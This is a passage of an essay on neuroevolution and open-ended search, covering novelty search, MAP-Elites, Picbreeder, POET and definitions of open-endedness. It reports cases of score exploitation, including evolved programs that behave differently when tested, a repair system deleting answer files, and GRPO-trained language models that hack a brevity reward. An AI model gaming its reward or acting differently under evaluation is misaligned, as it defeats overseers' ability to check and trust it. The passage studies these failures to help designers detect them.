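The categories can overlap. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, perhaps something like a buckyball, the hollow molecule shaped like a football. Their model of the forces between atoms both simulated each arrangement and scored it. The search achieved very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results scored just as well and broke a different physical law. Lehman and colleagues write that the physicists then ended the collaboration.

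Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

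Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Copying rates still rose, though less. Programs could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and they now performed those tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and could use its extra speed afterwards. In the third repair, which worked, Ofria dropped the separate test, tracked copying rates along each line of descent, and removed any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

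Designers can often correct a flawed score. GenProg, a system that evolves fixes for faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When used to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no items out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave every candidate full marks. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In each case the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour, and Lehman and colleagues report that the system eventually produced properly repaired programs.

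The repairs that lasted tended to remove whatever the exploit depended on. Sims removed the energy stored in a tall body, and Ofria removed the separate test that programs could respond to differently. Krcah's second score and the physicists' patch each blocked one bad result but left its cause in place. Height was still an advantage in Krcah's experiment, and the physicists' energy model still failed for impossible arrangements. This pattern is only a hint for designers because it comes from a handful of anecdotes.

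All the repairs came after somebody had seen the exploit. The score can't reveal an exploit, because an exploit by definition scores well. The clues came from elsewhere: Krcah's results were too good, Feldt's came too quickly, and the networks in the food experiment were too simple for the job. Lehman and colleagues advise designers to watch evolved behaviour regularly and to look for exploits in advance, as an adversary would. An exploit that looks like ordinary success may go unnoticed, in which case nobody repairs it or includes it in a collection of anecdotes.

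### Does gradient training exploit its scores more?

Networks trained by gradients also exploit their scores, which researchers call reward hacking. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines it as behaviour that maximises the written reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The survey argues that in large models reward hacking is no longer a collection of local bugs, partly because these models can reason about how people evaluate them. Ofria's programs evolved to behave differently under test even though they could not reason.

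Qiu and colleagues report that their evolution strategy for language models, introduced in the first section, is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to give shorter answers, and rewarded it only for brevity, not for correctness. They compared evolution with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that can include a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from the original model. Drift is measured by KL divergence, which is zero if the trained model gives every answer with the same probability as the original. For evolution, σ is the width of the random noise added to each copy's weights.

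| Method | Mean reward | Divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none |
| Evolution, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | none |
| Evolution, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | none |

Each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations, and the averages exclude runs with hacking. In those excluded runs, models trained with GRPO produced short strings of nonsensical symbols instead of words. The evolved models did not do this, even though they had no penalty for drift.

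This difference is real, but it comes from a small experiment. The two evolution settings in the table total eight runs, and eight runs without hacking can't exclude a true hacking rate as high as 31% at 95% confidence. GRPO also stopped hacking once β reached 0.0167, and its reward was then almost equal to the best evolved result. Evolution saved the designer the search for a suitable penalty, but the experiment tested only one model with one very simple score.

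Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning experiments with each word or symbol separately, so it has many chances to stumble on one that earns an undeserved reward. An evolution strategy makes one random change to all the weights and then judges the complete answer. It also favours a parent whose noisy copies do well on average:

average score = mean of R(θ + σε) over many random ε

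Here R is the reward, θ is the parent's weights and ε is the noise. Suppose an exploit scores 1.0, but only one noisy copy in five still performs it, and the others score 0.3. The average is 0.44, so an intended solution that scores 0.9 and keeps that score under the noise will beat it. Qiu and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that the noise smooths out a jagged reward, but they say it still lacks direct evidence.

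Even if the averaging argument is right, it covers only fragile exploits. Falling over is a sturdy one, because a slightly shorter pole falls too. A sturdy exploit could even have an advantage over an intended solution that needs fine balance, as spinning did over the textbook way of steering toward a light. Qiu and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call evolution strategies inherently less susceptible to reward hacking.

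A direct counterexample comes from a team at the University of Freiburg, which used an evolution strategy to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. Lehman and colleagues describe two exploits that it found. In one, the player repeatedly jumped off the platform and drew an enemy over the edge with it, which earned the points for a kill and left it with as many lives as before. It did this until time ran out. In the other, the player finished the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on to the next level and kept awarding points. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The noise did not prevent this second exploit, although its dependence on a particular sequence makes it seem fragile.

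Qiu and colleagues also suggest that evolved models are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the original. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* gives some reason for doubt. It trained a smaller Qwen model on the Countdown puzzle and, as training went on, tested it on HellaSwag, which measures everyday reasoning. Under evolution, HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after the puzzle score had levelled off, to about 10% below its best, whereas under GRPO it held steady. After 500 iterations, the evolved weights had also moved roughly a thousand times as far from the original as GRPO's. Neither study measured guardrails. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because a model can diverge little on one task and still get worse at another.

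A faulty evaluator can mislead even a model that stays close to the original. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a language model's score: changing its weights, choosing among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Wahi derives an upper limit on how much a faulty evaluator can mislead a model that stays within a given distance of the original. The limit does not show which method will come closest to it. In Wahi's worked example, that depends on where the fault in the scoring lies, and different methods end up favouring different behaviour.

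One practical advantage of rewriting the prompt is that a person can read the result. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) applied GEPA, a method that improves a model's written instructions without gradients, to tasks with exploitable scores. The search found the exploits and described them in the instructions in plain language. When the researchers deleted those passages before using the model, it behaved better and kept its legitimate gains. Evolved weights contain no such passages, so the designer has to find the exploit by watching what the network does.

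## Searching without a fixed goal

Every exploit in the previous section earned a high score, so one response is to select networks without scoring them against a goal. Channon (1996) gave another reason to drop the fitness function, arguing that nobody can write a score for intelligence because nobody can specify what it is. Something still has to determine which networks reproduce, and each substitute researchers have tried leaves the designer with a different kind of control.

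### Survival in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains how survival selection worked in Tierra, the world of self-copying programs where parasites evolved. Ray put a single 80-instruction program, which could only copy itself, into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Every program received processor time in turn. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper started deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom and moved up when they made errors. Programs mutated through random bit flips.

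A single flipped bit was enough to produce the first parasites. Before copying itself, the ancestor measures its length by searching for the marks at its beginning and end. The end mark is 1110, and the copying routine starts with a similar mark, 1100. If a mutation changes the third symbol of 1100 to a 1, the program mistakes the start of its copying routine for its own end. It then measures 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring are 45 instructions long and depend on the copying routine of a neighbour within a few hundred instructions.

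The parasites changed what other programs needed in order to survive. Programs of 79 instructions evolved to resist them, and then parasites of 51 instructions evolved to get round the resistance. Another kind of host let a parasite start the host's copying routine but never handed back control. It overwrote the parasite's record of its own position and length, so that the parasite's processor time went into copying the host. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction. Ray argues that selection by criteria built into a simulator can never be as creative as free evolution, because freely evolving programs find ways to exploit each other that no designer would think of.

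Ray did keep one direct control. Each program's processor time per turn was proportional to its length raised to a power that Ray chose. A power of one made selection neutral about size, a lower power favoured short programs, and a higher power favoured long ones. Parasites multiplied when Ray favoured short programs, and in one run that favoured long programs, some grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Under the neutral setting, lengths stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of executed instructions or more, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million. The setting controlled the direction of change in length, but not how or when programs would achieve it.

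Ray also quotes Cariani, a theorist of emergence, who warns that devices that evolve their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because their criteria might well diverge from ours.

### Neural networks in PolyWorld

Tierra's programs had no neural networks, but Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a world from 1994 in which networks evolved under survival selection. PolyWorld is a plane where food grows and simulated organisms move. The program draws the view from each organism's position and feeds the pixel colours into that organism's network. A few of the neurons make the organism eat, mate, fight, move or turn. All activity, including the network's, uses energy, which the organism regains by eating food or dead organisms. If two organisms overlap while both have their mating neuron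 switched on, the program mixes and mutates their genomes to make a child.

The genome sets the body's size and strength, the number of neurons, and how densely groups of neurons connect. During the organism's life, Hebbian learning then adjusts the weight of each connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, without using a reward.

Survival alone could not always get a population started. Yaeger therefore used a fitness function until births could sustain the population, after which survival was the only criterion. The function gave credit for eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy in reserve and moving. Some populations never needed it, and others never became self-sustaining even with its help.

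In one early world, whose edges wrapped around, the organisms ran straight ahead at full speed with their eating and mating neurons on. They bumped into enough food and partners to persist. In other worlds, organisms that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, killed and ate one another. At that stage parents did not have to give their young any of their own energy, so every birth created energy from nothing. Evolution can therefore exploit a mistake in the rules of the world even when there is no fitness function.

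When Yaeger made parents supply their offspring's energy, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners. Yaeger also removed the food that a death normally leaves behind, to test whether the cannibals depended on eating the dead. They still evolved, so their main advantage was having mates nearby.

None of these strategies required vision. Later organisms fled or fought back when attacked, and slowed down when they reached food. In the most recent simulation they also circled food and followed each other in small swarms. Yaeger never saw either behaviour in organisms with the older type of network, in which every neuron could connect to every other. The designer influenced evolution through the edges of the world, the energy rules and the way genomes specified wiring, but never asked for a particular behaviour.

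Lehman and Stanley observe in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that innovation in PolyWorld and Tierra-like systems seems to slow down eventually. They propose selecting for novelty directly instead of building a world and waiting for novelty to appear.

### Novelty search

Their method, novelty search, is also meant to overcome a weakness of fitness functions that they call deception. A fitness function is deceptive if following it leads away from the solution. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when its victim pulls. To escape, the victim must first push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

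A maze can work in the same way. Suppose a robot's score depends on its straight-line distance from the goal when time runs out, and a dead end runs almost up to the goal but stops at a wall. Robots that enter the dead end score well, so selection fills the population with them. The real route starts by leading away from the goal, so a robot that has learned only the first half of it scores badly and leaves no offspring.

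Novelty search leaves the goal out of selection. The designer instead chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that records what a network did. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Run every network and record its descriptor.
2. Measure how far each descriptor lies from those of the current population and from an archive of earlier behaviours.
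3. Average the distances to the k nearest of these behaviours to get the novelty score.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Let the networks with the highest scores reproduce.

As a formula, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour and the sum runs over the k nearest. In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance between two stopping points.

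In a small example, the goal is at (0, 10), just behind the wall of a dead end. Five earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 7), (0, 8), (1, 8) and (5, 3). Two new robots, P and Q, are measured against those five with k = 3.

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to goal | Three smallest squared distances | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 7) | 3.2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 |
| Q | (8, 2) | 11.3 | 10, 68, 85 | 54.3 |

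A fitness function based on distance would select P, which is in the crowded dead end. Novelty search selects Q, which is far from the goal but somewhere new. Q's advantage does not last. If Q enters the archive and three of its offspring stop one unit away from it, the next robot to stop at (8, 2) scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.7. To score well again, robots have to stop in places that earlier ones have not reached.

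Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of selection on two mazes. The robot had six distance sensors, four sensors that showed the direction of the goal, and two outputs for turning and driving. They evolved its network with NEAT, using the same settings each time and allowing up to 250,000 evaluations per run. As a control, they gave networks random scores.

| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
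|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Distance to goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search averaged 18,274 evaluations to find a solution, against 56,334 for scoring by distance. On the hard maze, scoring by distance worked no better than assigning random scores. This shows how badly a sensible-looking score can mislead a search, although Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive.

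They also tested a simulated two-legged robot that could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor was the robot's position at each second of a 15-second trial. Falling as far as possible scores better on distance than a first clumsy step, so this task is deceptive too. Novelty search at first rewards falling in new ways, but once the population has tried them all, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. Over 50 runs, walkers evolved by novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for those selected by distance. The best walkers from the two methods covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively.

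Novelty search is a good way to reach a goal only if the number of possible behaviours is limited. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. A robot's behaviour could then count as new just because it stopped at a different spot outside, even if it had learned nothing about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs. Selecting robots by their distance to the goal solved it in 2, so going back to that fitness function would not have helped.

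The method also does less well as mazes get harder, even with the walls in place. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, a 2017 comparison, tuned k separately for each maze, but successful runs still fell from 49 on the medium maze to 24 on the hardest.

The archive's size can also be a problem. Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 behaviours on the hard maze and still solved the maze in all 40 runs. But *BR-NS* (2021) warns that in spaces with more dimensions, a search whose archive is too small can keep returning to areas it has already explored, because the archive no longer has a record of them.

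### Minimal criteria and elites

A minimal criterion, a condition that a network must meet before it can reproduce, can help keep novelty search out of useless regions. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. In the maze without outer walls, the condition could be that the robot must stop inside the maze. Networks that meet it compete only on novelty, so the designer can rule out a kind of behaviour without ranking the behaviours that remain.

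The condition must be easy enough for some early networks to pass, or there will be nothing to select. In PolyWorld, the condition was successful reproduction, and Yaeger had to supply a temporary score when the first populations could not meet it.

MAP-Elites scores networks, but each one competes only with networks that behave similarly. Mouret describes how the program divides the space of descriptors into cells and stores the best network found so far in each, called the elite. It picks an elite at random, mutates it, runs the result and finds the cell that matches the new behaviour. The program stores the new network in that cell if the cell is empty or its current elite has a lower score, and otherwise discards the new network.

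Suppose the fastest gait found for a legged robot covers 90 centimetres, and a mutation produces a gait that hardly uses the front left leg and covers only 40. Ordinary selection would delete the new gait. MAP-Elites compares it only with gaits of the same kind. Mouret's analogy is that tigers are not fitter than deep-sea fish, because the two never compete. MAP-Elites therefore keeps the new gait if the best earlier one of its kind covered 30 centimetres.

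MAP-Elites produced the collection of gaits that included walking on elbows. The collection contained about 15,000 gaits, each described by 36 numbers and scored on the distance covered in five simulated seconds. After an injury, the robot tried about a dozen of them, using the results of each trial to choose the next, so the designers did not have to predict the injury. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced the algorithm, emphasises that such a collection shows people what is possible and what they would give up by choosing one kind of solution over another. The designer can therefore leave part of the choice until after the search.

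This approach needs a lot of computation. Building the gait collection took a few million simulated trials, and the grid grows quickly with each added feature. With five levels per feature, six features give 15,625 cells and twelve give 244 million. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce the number of trials by using what elites have in common. Even when elites behave very differently, their genomes tend to lie in one small part of the space of possible genomes, which makes combining two parents more useful here than in ordinary neuroevolution.

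### The designer's choices come back

The main objection to both novelty search and MAP-Elites is that the designer still decides what counts as different. Mouret gives the example of a descriptor that records a robot's path across the floor. If a robot evolved to fly, the descriptor would record only the path beneath it, so the search would not distinguish flying from walking the same path. To reward flight as new, the designer would have to think of it in advance and also record height. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) identifies describing behaviour as the most challenging aspect of novelty search.

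Lehman and Stanley tested how much the descriptor matters on the hard maze. First they recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run instead of once, which gave descriptors of 400 numbers. Performance did not drop significantly, even though this made the space of possible behaviours enormous. They attribute this to NEAT, which starts with small networks and so finds simple behaviours before chaotic ones. Then they made the descriptor cruder by dividing the maze into a grid of four by four squares and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. The search still worked, but took about three times as many evaluations.

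Using distance to the goal as the descriptor did hurt novelty search, which then solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. All robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical, so a robot on the real route could fail to count as novel because another had already reached the same distance in the dead end. The descriptor can be vague as long as it doesn't merge behaviours that lead to different places.

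These results answer part of the objection. A designer can choose a descriptor without knowing the route to a solution, whereas a good fitness function has to reward the steps along that route. But all these descriptors were based on the robot's location, which Lehman and Stanley chose because the goal was to reach a particular place. The experiments do not show that novelty search would solve the maze if the descriptor recorded something unrelated, such as how often the robot turned.

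Another reply is to have the computer learn the descriptor. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) points out that the behaviour space is usually designed by hand from prior knowledge of the system and the task, and uses a learned one instead. The designer no longer has to list the features but still chooses the data they are learned from. If that data leaves out a robot's height, for example, the descriptor could not register flight.

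Researchers can also use novelty search together with a fixed goal. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley likewise suggest using novelty search to find an approximate solution and a fitness function to refine it.

Keeping an archive can help even in a large space, if the descriptor suits the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes Go-Explore, a program that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character collects keys in an underground labyrinth. Go-Explore stored every new combination of location and possessions with the actions that led to it, and replaced those actions whenever it found a faster way. It repeatedly returned to a stored situation and tried random moves from there.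 Go-Explore beat the human world record without a neural network or any reward for collecting keys. Its designers chose location and possessions as the features to track, but did not specify how to win.

Any such search is also limited to the one task it is given. Later systems are designed to overcome this limit by evolving new tasks along with the networks.

### An alien face that became a car

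People can judge whether something is interesting without first defining "interesting". Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley and students created, used human judgement in place of a descriptor. It showed each visitor 15 pictures, and the ones the visitor picked became the parents of the next 15. Visitors could also continue from pictures that other people had bred. Their choices steered evolution, but they did not have to pursue a common target.

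Each picture came from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. The network takes the coordinates of one pixel and that pixel's distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The computer draws the picture by running the network once for every pixel. The units in a CPPN use a variety of curves, including sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves centred on zero, which produce symmetry because they have the same value at equal distances to the left and right. NEAT added units and connections as the pictures evolved.

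One day in 2007, Stanley started breeding a picture that looked like an alien's face. The round eyes happened to move down until they resembled wheels, so Stanley bred a sports car instead. According to Quanta Magazine, Stanley kept thinking that trying to breed a car from scratch might never have worked. Stanley then traced the ancestry of other striking pictures on the site and found that nearly all had descended from pictures that looked completely different.

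Mouret recounts a later, more direct test in which researchers took a finished Picbreeder picture as a target and ran an automatic search that selected for pixel-by-pixel similarity to it. The search never came close, although it used the same kind of network and the same mutations that had produced the picture, so a path to it existed. The picture's ancestors had not resembled it, and selection for resemblance would have discarded them.

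Mouret adds that Picbreeder's users did have goals, such as making a picture look like a familiar object. They could change the goal when they found something better, which a fixed score does not allow.

### Inside two networks that draw the same skull

Evolution fails to reproduce a Picbreeder picture when given it as a target, but gradient training can reproduce one exactly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether two networks with the same output also work the same way. They took a skull-drawing CPPN that Picbreeder users had evolved and rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, on the colour of every pixel until its skull looked identical.

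A CPPN is small enough for researchers to see everything it does. Each unit has a value for every pixel, so researchers can display the unit's complete behaviour as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures became symmetrical in the early layers and stayed that way. Different units corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were irregular patchworks in all 12 inner layers, and symmetry appeared only in the output.

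Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it builds the left and right halves separately, and entangled, because one weight affects features that should be independent. They chose the examples that showed each network at its best, and published the full set of changes so others could check them. They found the same contrast for two more Picbreeder pictures, and when they used a more standard type of unit in the trained network.

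If this holds more widely, a designer who gives up control during the search could regain some of it afterwards by adjusting individual weights, such as one that changes only the mouth. Picbreeder may have favoured such networks because a picture is more likely to have descendants if its mutants are still worth choosing, and a network whose mutations break the symmetry produces mostly poor pictures. Mouret describes a similar effect in novelty search, which indirectly selects for genomes that can produce new behaviour with few changes.

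The comparison does not show that the absence of a fixed goal caused the difference. The evolved network began small, grew and changed by mutation, and people had chosen every one of its ancestors. The trained network had its full size from the start and changed by gradients, without people choosing its earlier versions. The pictures also favour the evolved networks, because people had picked them from what such networks happened to draw. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain and say they are not arguing for Picbreeder as a better way to train networks.

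They suspect that large language models have the same fault. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the total wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain even when the answers are right. The skull shows that this is possible. Better answers therefore can't count as evidence against the hypothesis, and testing it would require looking inside the larger models.

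Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce the same disorder, which would mean that the target causes it rather than the gradients. The skull is a poor picture for testing this if evolution aimed at such pictures never reaches them. A test with a simpler picture, which evolution can reach by the same mutations with either a fixed target or free choice, would distinguish the two explanations.

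## Open-ended search: generating new problems along with new networks

Novelty search and MAP-Elites can run out of new behaviour to find, because their task never changes. Open-ended search is meant to avoid this by generating new problems along with the networks that solve them. The designer sets the rules that generate tasks instead of choosing each task.

### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

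*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker like the one in the first section. A short list of numbers specifies the height of each course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

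A run starts with one flat course and one network with random weights. The program then repeats four steps, though it carries out only the third in every iteration:

1. It picks courses whose networks score at least 200, copies them and changes some of their numbers, for example by raising the tallest stump by 0.2 units.
2. It tries the parent course's network on each new course. A score below 50 means the course is too hard for now, and a score above 300 means it is too easy, so the program discards both kinds. Among the rest it prefers the courses that differ most from earlier ones.
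3. It trains every network on its own course with one step of an evolution strategy, using 512 noisy copies.
4. It tests networks from the other courses on each course. If a visiting network beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The filter in step 2 makes difficulty rise gradually. Stumps are at most 0.4 units high when they first appear, so reaching 2.4 units, a height Wang and colleagues class as challenging, takes at least ten more mutations that increase stump height.

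The transfers in step 4 can help in ways nobody planned. In one run, a network on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. The program copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 the program tried this network back on the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. With 3,000 iterations of training, the upright gait scored 349 on flat ground and the crouch scored 309. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each run succeeded. Without transfers, POET solved no course in its hardest category, which combines high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

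Wang and colleagues then tested whether direct training could solve the courses that POET had generated. They trained new networks from scratch on five of the courses, with the same evolution strategy and five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on steep steps and 19.2 on a mixture, all far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The networks learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because that avoided the penalty for falling.

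A planned curriculum did somewhat better. It started on flat ground and gradually became harder until it reached the target course, with as much training as POET had spent on that course and its ancestors. It solved many courses in the easiest of three categories but failed on the harder ones. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated both tests on 15 courses and added PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Direct training and the curriculum solved courses from early in POET's runs but did significantly worse than POET on later ones, even with equal computation.

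All these tests used courses that POET had already solved. They show that POET can reach skills that direct training misses, but they don't show that it could master a course chosen in advance, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that POET can't guarantee this. Someone who needs a robot to cross a particular ravine might run POET for ten days on 256 processor cores, as Wang and colleagues did, and get excellent walkers for other terrain but none that can cross the ravine.

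*Enhanced POET* also removed one of the designer's choices. The original program compared courses by their stumps, gaps and roughness, so the designer had to decide which features made courses different. The new version compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. Suppose walker A is best on flat ground, B second and C last, because C wastes energy by holding one leg high. Scaling the ranks from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a course with stumps, C's raised leg helps and the order reverses, giving (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. If slightly rougher ground leaves the order unchanged, that course is at distance zero from the flat one and doesn't count as new. On the original kind of course, this measure needed 82% more computation to produce the same variety, but it also works for courses whose features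 nobody has listed.

### A definition based on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts. In POET, an artifact is a course together with its walker. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, artifact T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E[ ] means its average over any randomness in the system. An open-ended system must meet two conditions.

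Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that, if the observer stops learning at time t, there is always a later artifact T′ that is harder to predict than artifact T. Learnability means that the observer predicts T better after seeing the longer history up to t′ than after seeing only the history up to t.

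The simplest error that meets both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. After ten artifacts, the observer's error is 10 for the twentieth and 11 for the twenty-first, so novelty holds. Seeing five more reduces the error for the twentieth from 10 to 5, so learnability holds too.

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why they need both conditions. A screen of random static is learnable at first, but once the observer knows the odds of each pixel's colour, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. If somebody keeps switching to channels with new, unrelated kinds of static, the observer may be surprised each time, but past channels don't help predict the next. POET meets both conditions for a while because its mutations are random but small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features.

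### What a designer can still know in advance

An observer cannot predict the whole future of a system that is open-ended to them. If they could predict every artifact after t without error, E[ℓ(t, T)] would be zero for every T, and no later artifact could have the larger error that the novelty condition requires. This follows from the definition of "open-ended" and is not evidence that any real system is unpredictable. If a designer can predict everything a system will do, the system isn't open-ended to that designer.

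The definition still allows good short-range forecasts. In the example above, the error for the next artifact stays at 1 however long the system runs. Long-range errors can also keep growing without exceeding a fixed limit, as in the series 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on.

It also allows firm limits on what the system produces. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended to human experts. The experts could not foresee its strategies, but they could be certain it would never play an illegal move. Similarly, POET's designers capped gaps at ten units, and that cap holds even for courses they never imagined. Enforcing a limit requires checking each artifact as it appears, which is much easier than predicting it.

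Limits give the designer only partial control. The designer has to express them in known terms, so they can miss effects like those in Thompson's circuit. Limits that are too tight also stop the search from producing anything new. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow. Limits also only exclude things, and Hughes and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to direct such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

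### Novel to whom?

Other definitions put less weight on prediction. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, their evolution must create new ways of meeting it, they must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their genetic encoding must not cap their complexity. A designer can check whether a world's rules meet these conditions before running it, but the conditions apply only to evolution and do not guarantee success. In 2023, Olivier Sigaud and colleagues proposed that a process is open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something new to the observer. Hughes and colleagues object that this leaves "new" too vague to exclude the television static. They also offer a version of their own definition based on compression, in which later artifacts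 take more bits to describe given a fixed history, but any artifact takes fewer bits given a longer history. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions, but have not proved it.

The main objection to any such definition is that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in a program that was still approaching it. An average player would be surprised early on, but the program would stop being open-ended for that player once they could no longer learn from its moves. Forgetting has the same effect. Someone reading increasingly hard articles on calculus may forget what a derivative is and then find the article on the chain rule harder, despite all the earlier reading.

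Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed, for example by testing how well people predict a system's next results. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable explanation and favours the shortest. The second reply has little practical use because no person or computer can fully carry out the method. The first is enough for questions of control, where the relevant observers are the people responsible for the system. If they can no longer learn from its results, the system is no longer open-ended to them, and they can no longer supervise it properly.

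### Language models as judges and inventors

POET's filter keeps courses that are learnable and different, but a search could meet both tests with endless trivial variations. *OMNI* (2023), short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting and trains its agent on those that are also learnable. Because the language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, it can stand in for human judges like Picbreeder's visitors. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was improving.

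*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) applies the same idea to environments written as program code. Code can describe far more than POET's list of stumps and gaps, but most random changes to a program break it. Language models can propose sensible changes instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this use of language models to Evolution through Large Models, a method that uses a model trained on code as the mutation operator.

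Language models therefore replace the designer's manual choices of what counts as interesting and how candidates vary. This keeps the search closer to what people care about, which Hughes and colleagues see as the main attraction. But the designer can't inspect the model's criteria as easily as a behaviour descriptor, and a model trained on past human writing may miss something valuable because nobody has written about it.

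### Agents that rewrite their own code

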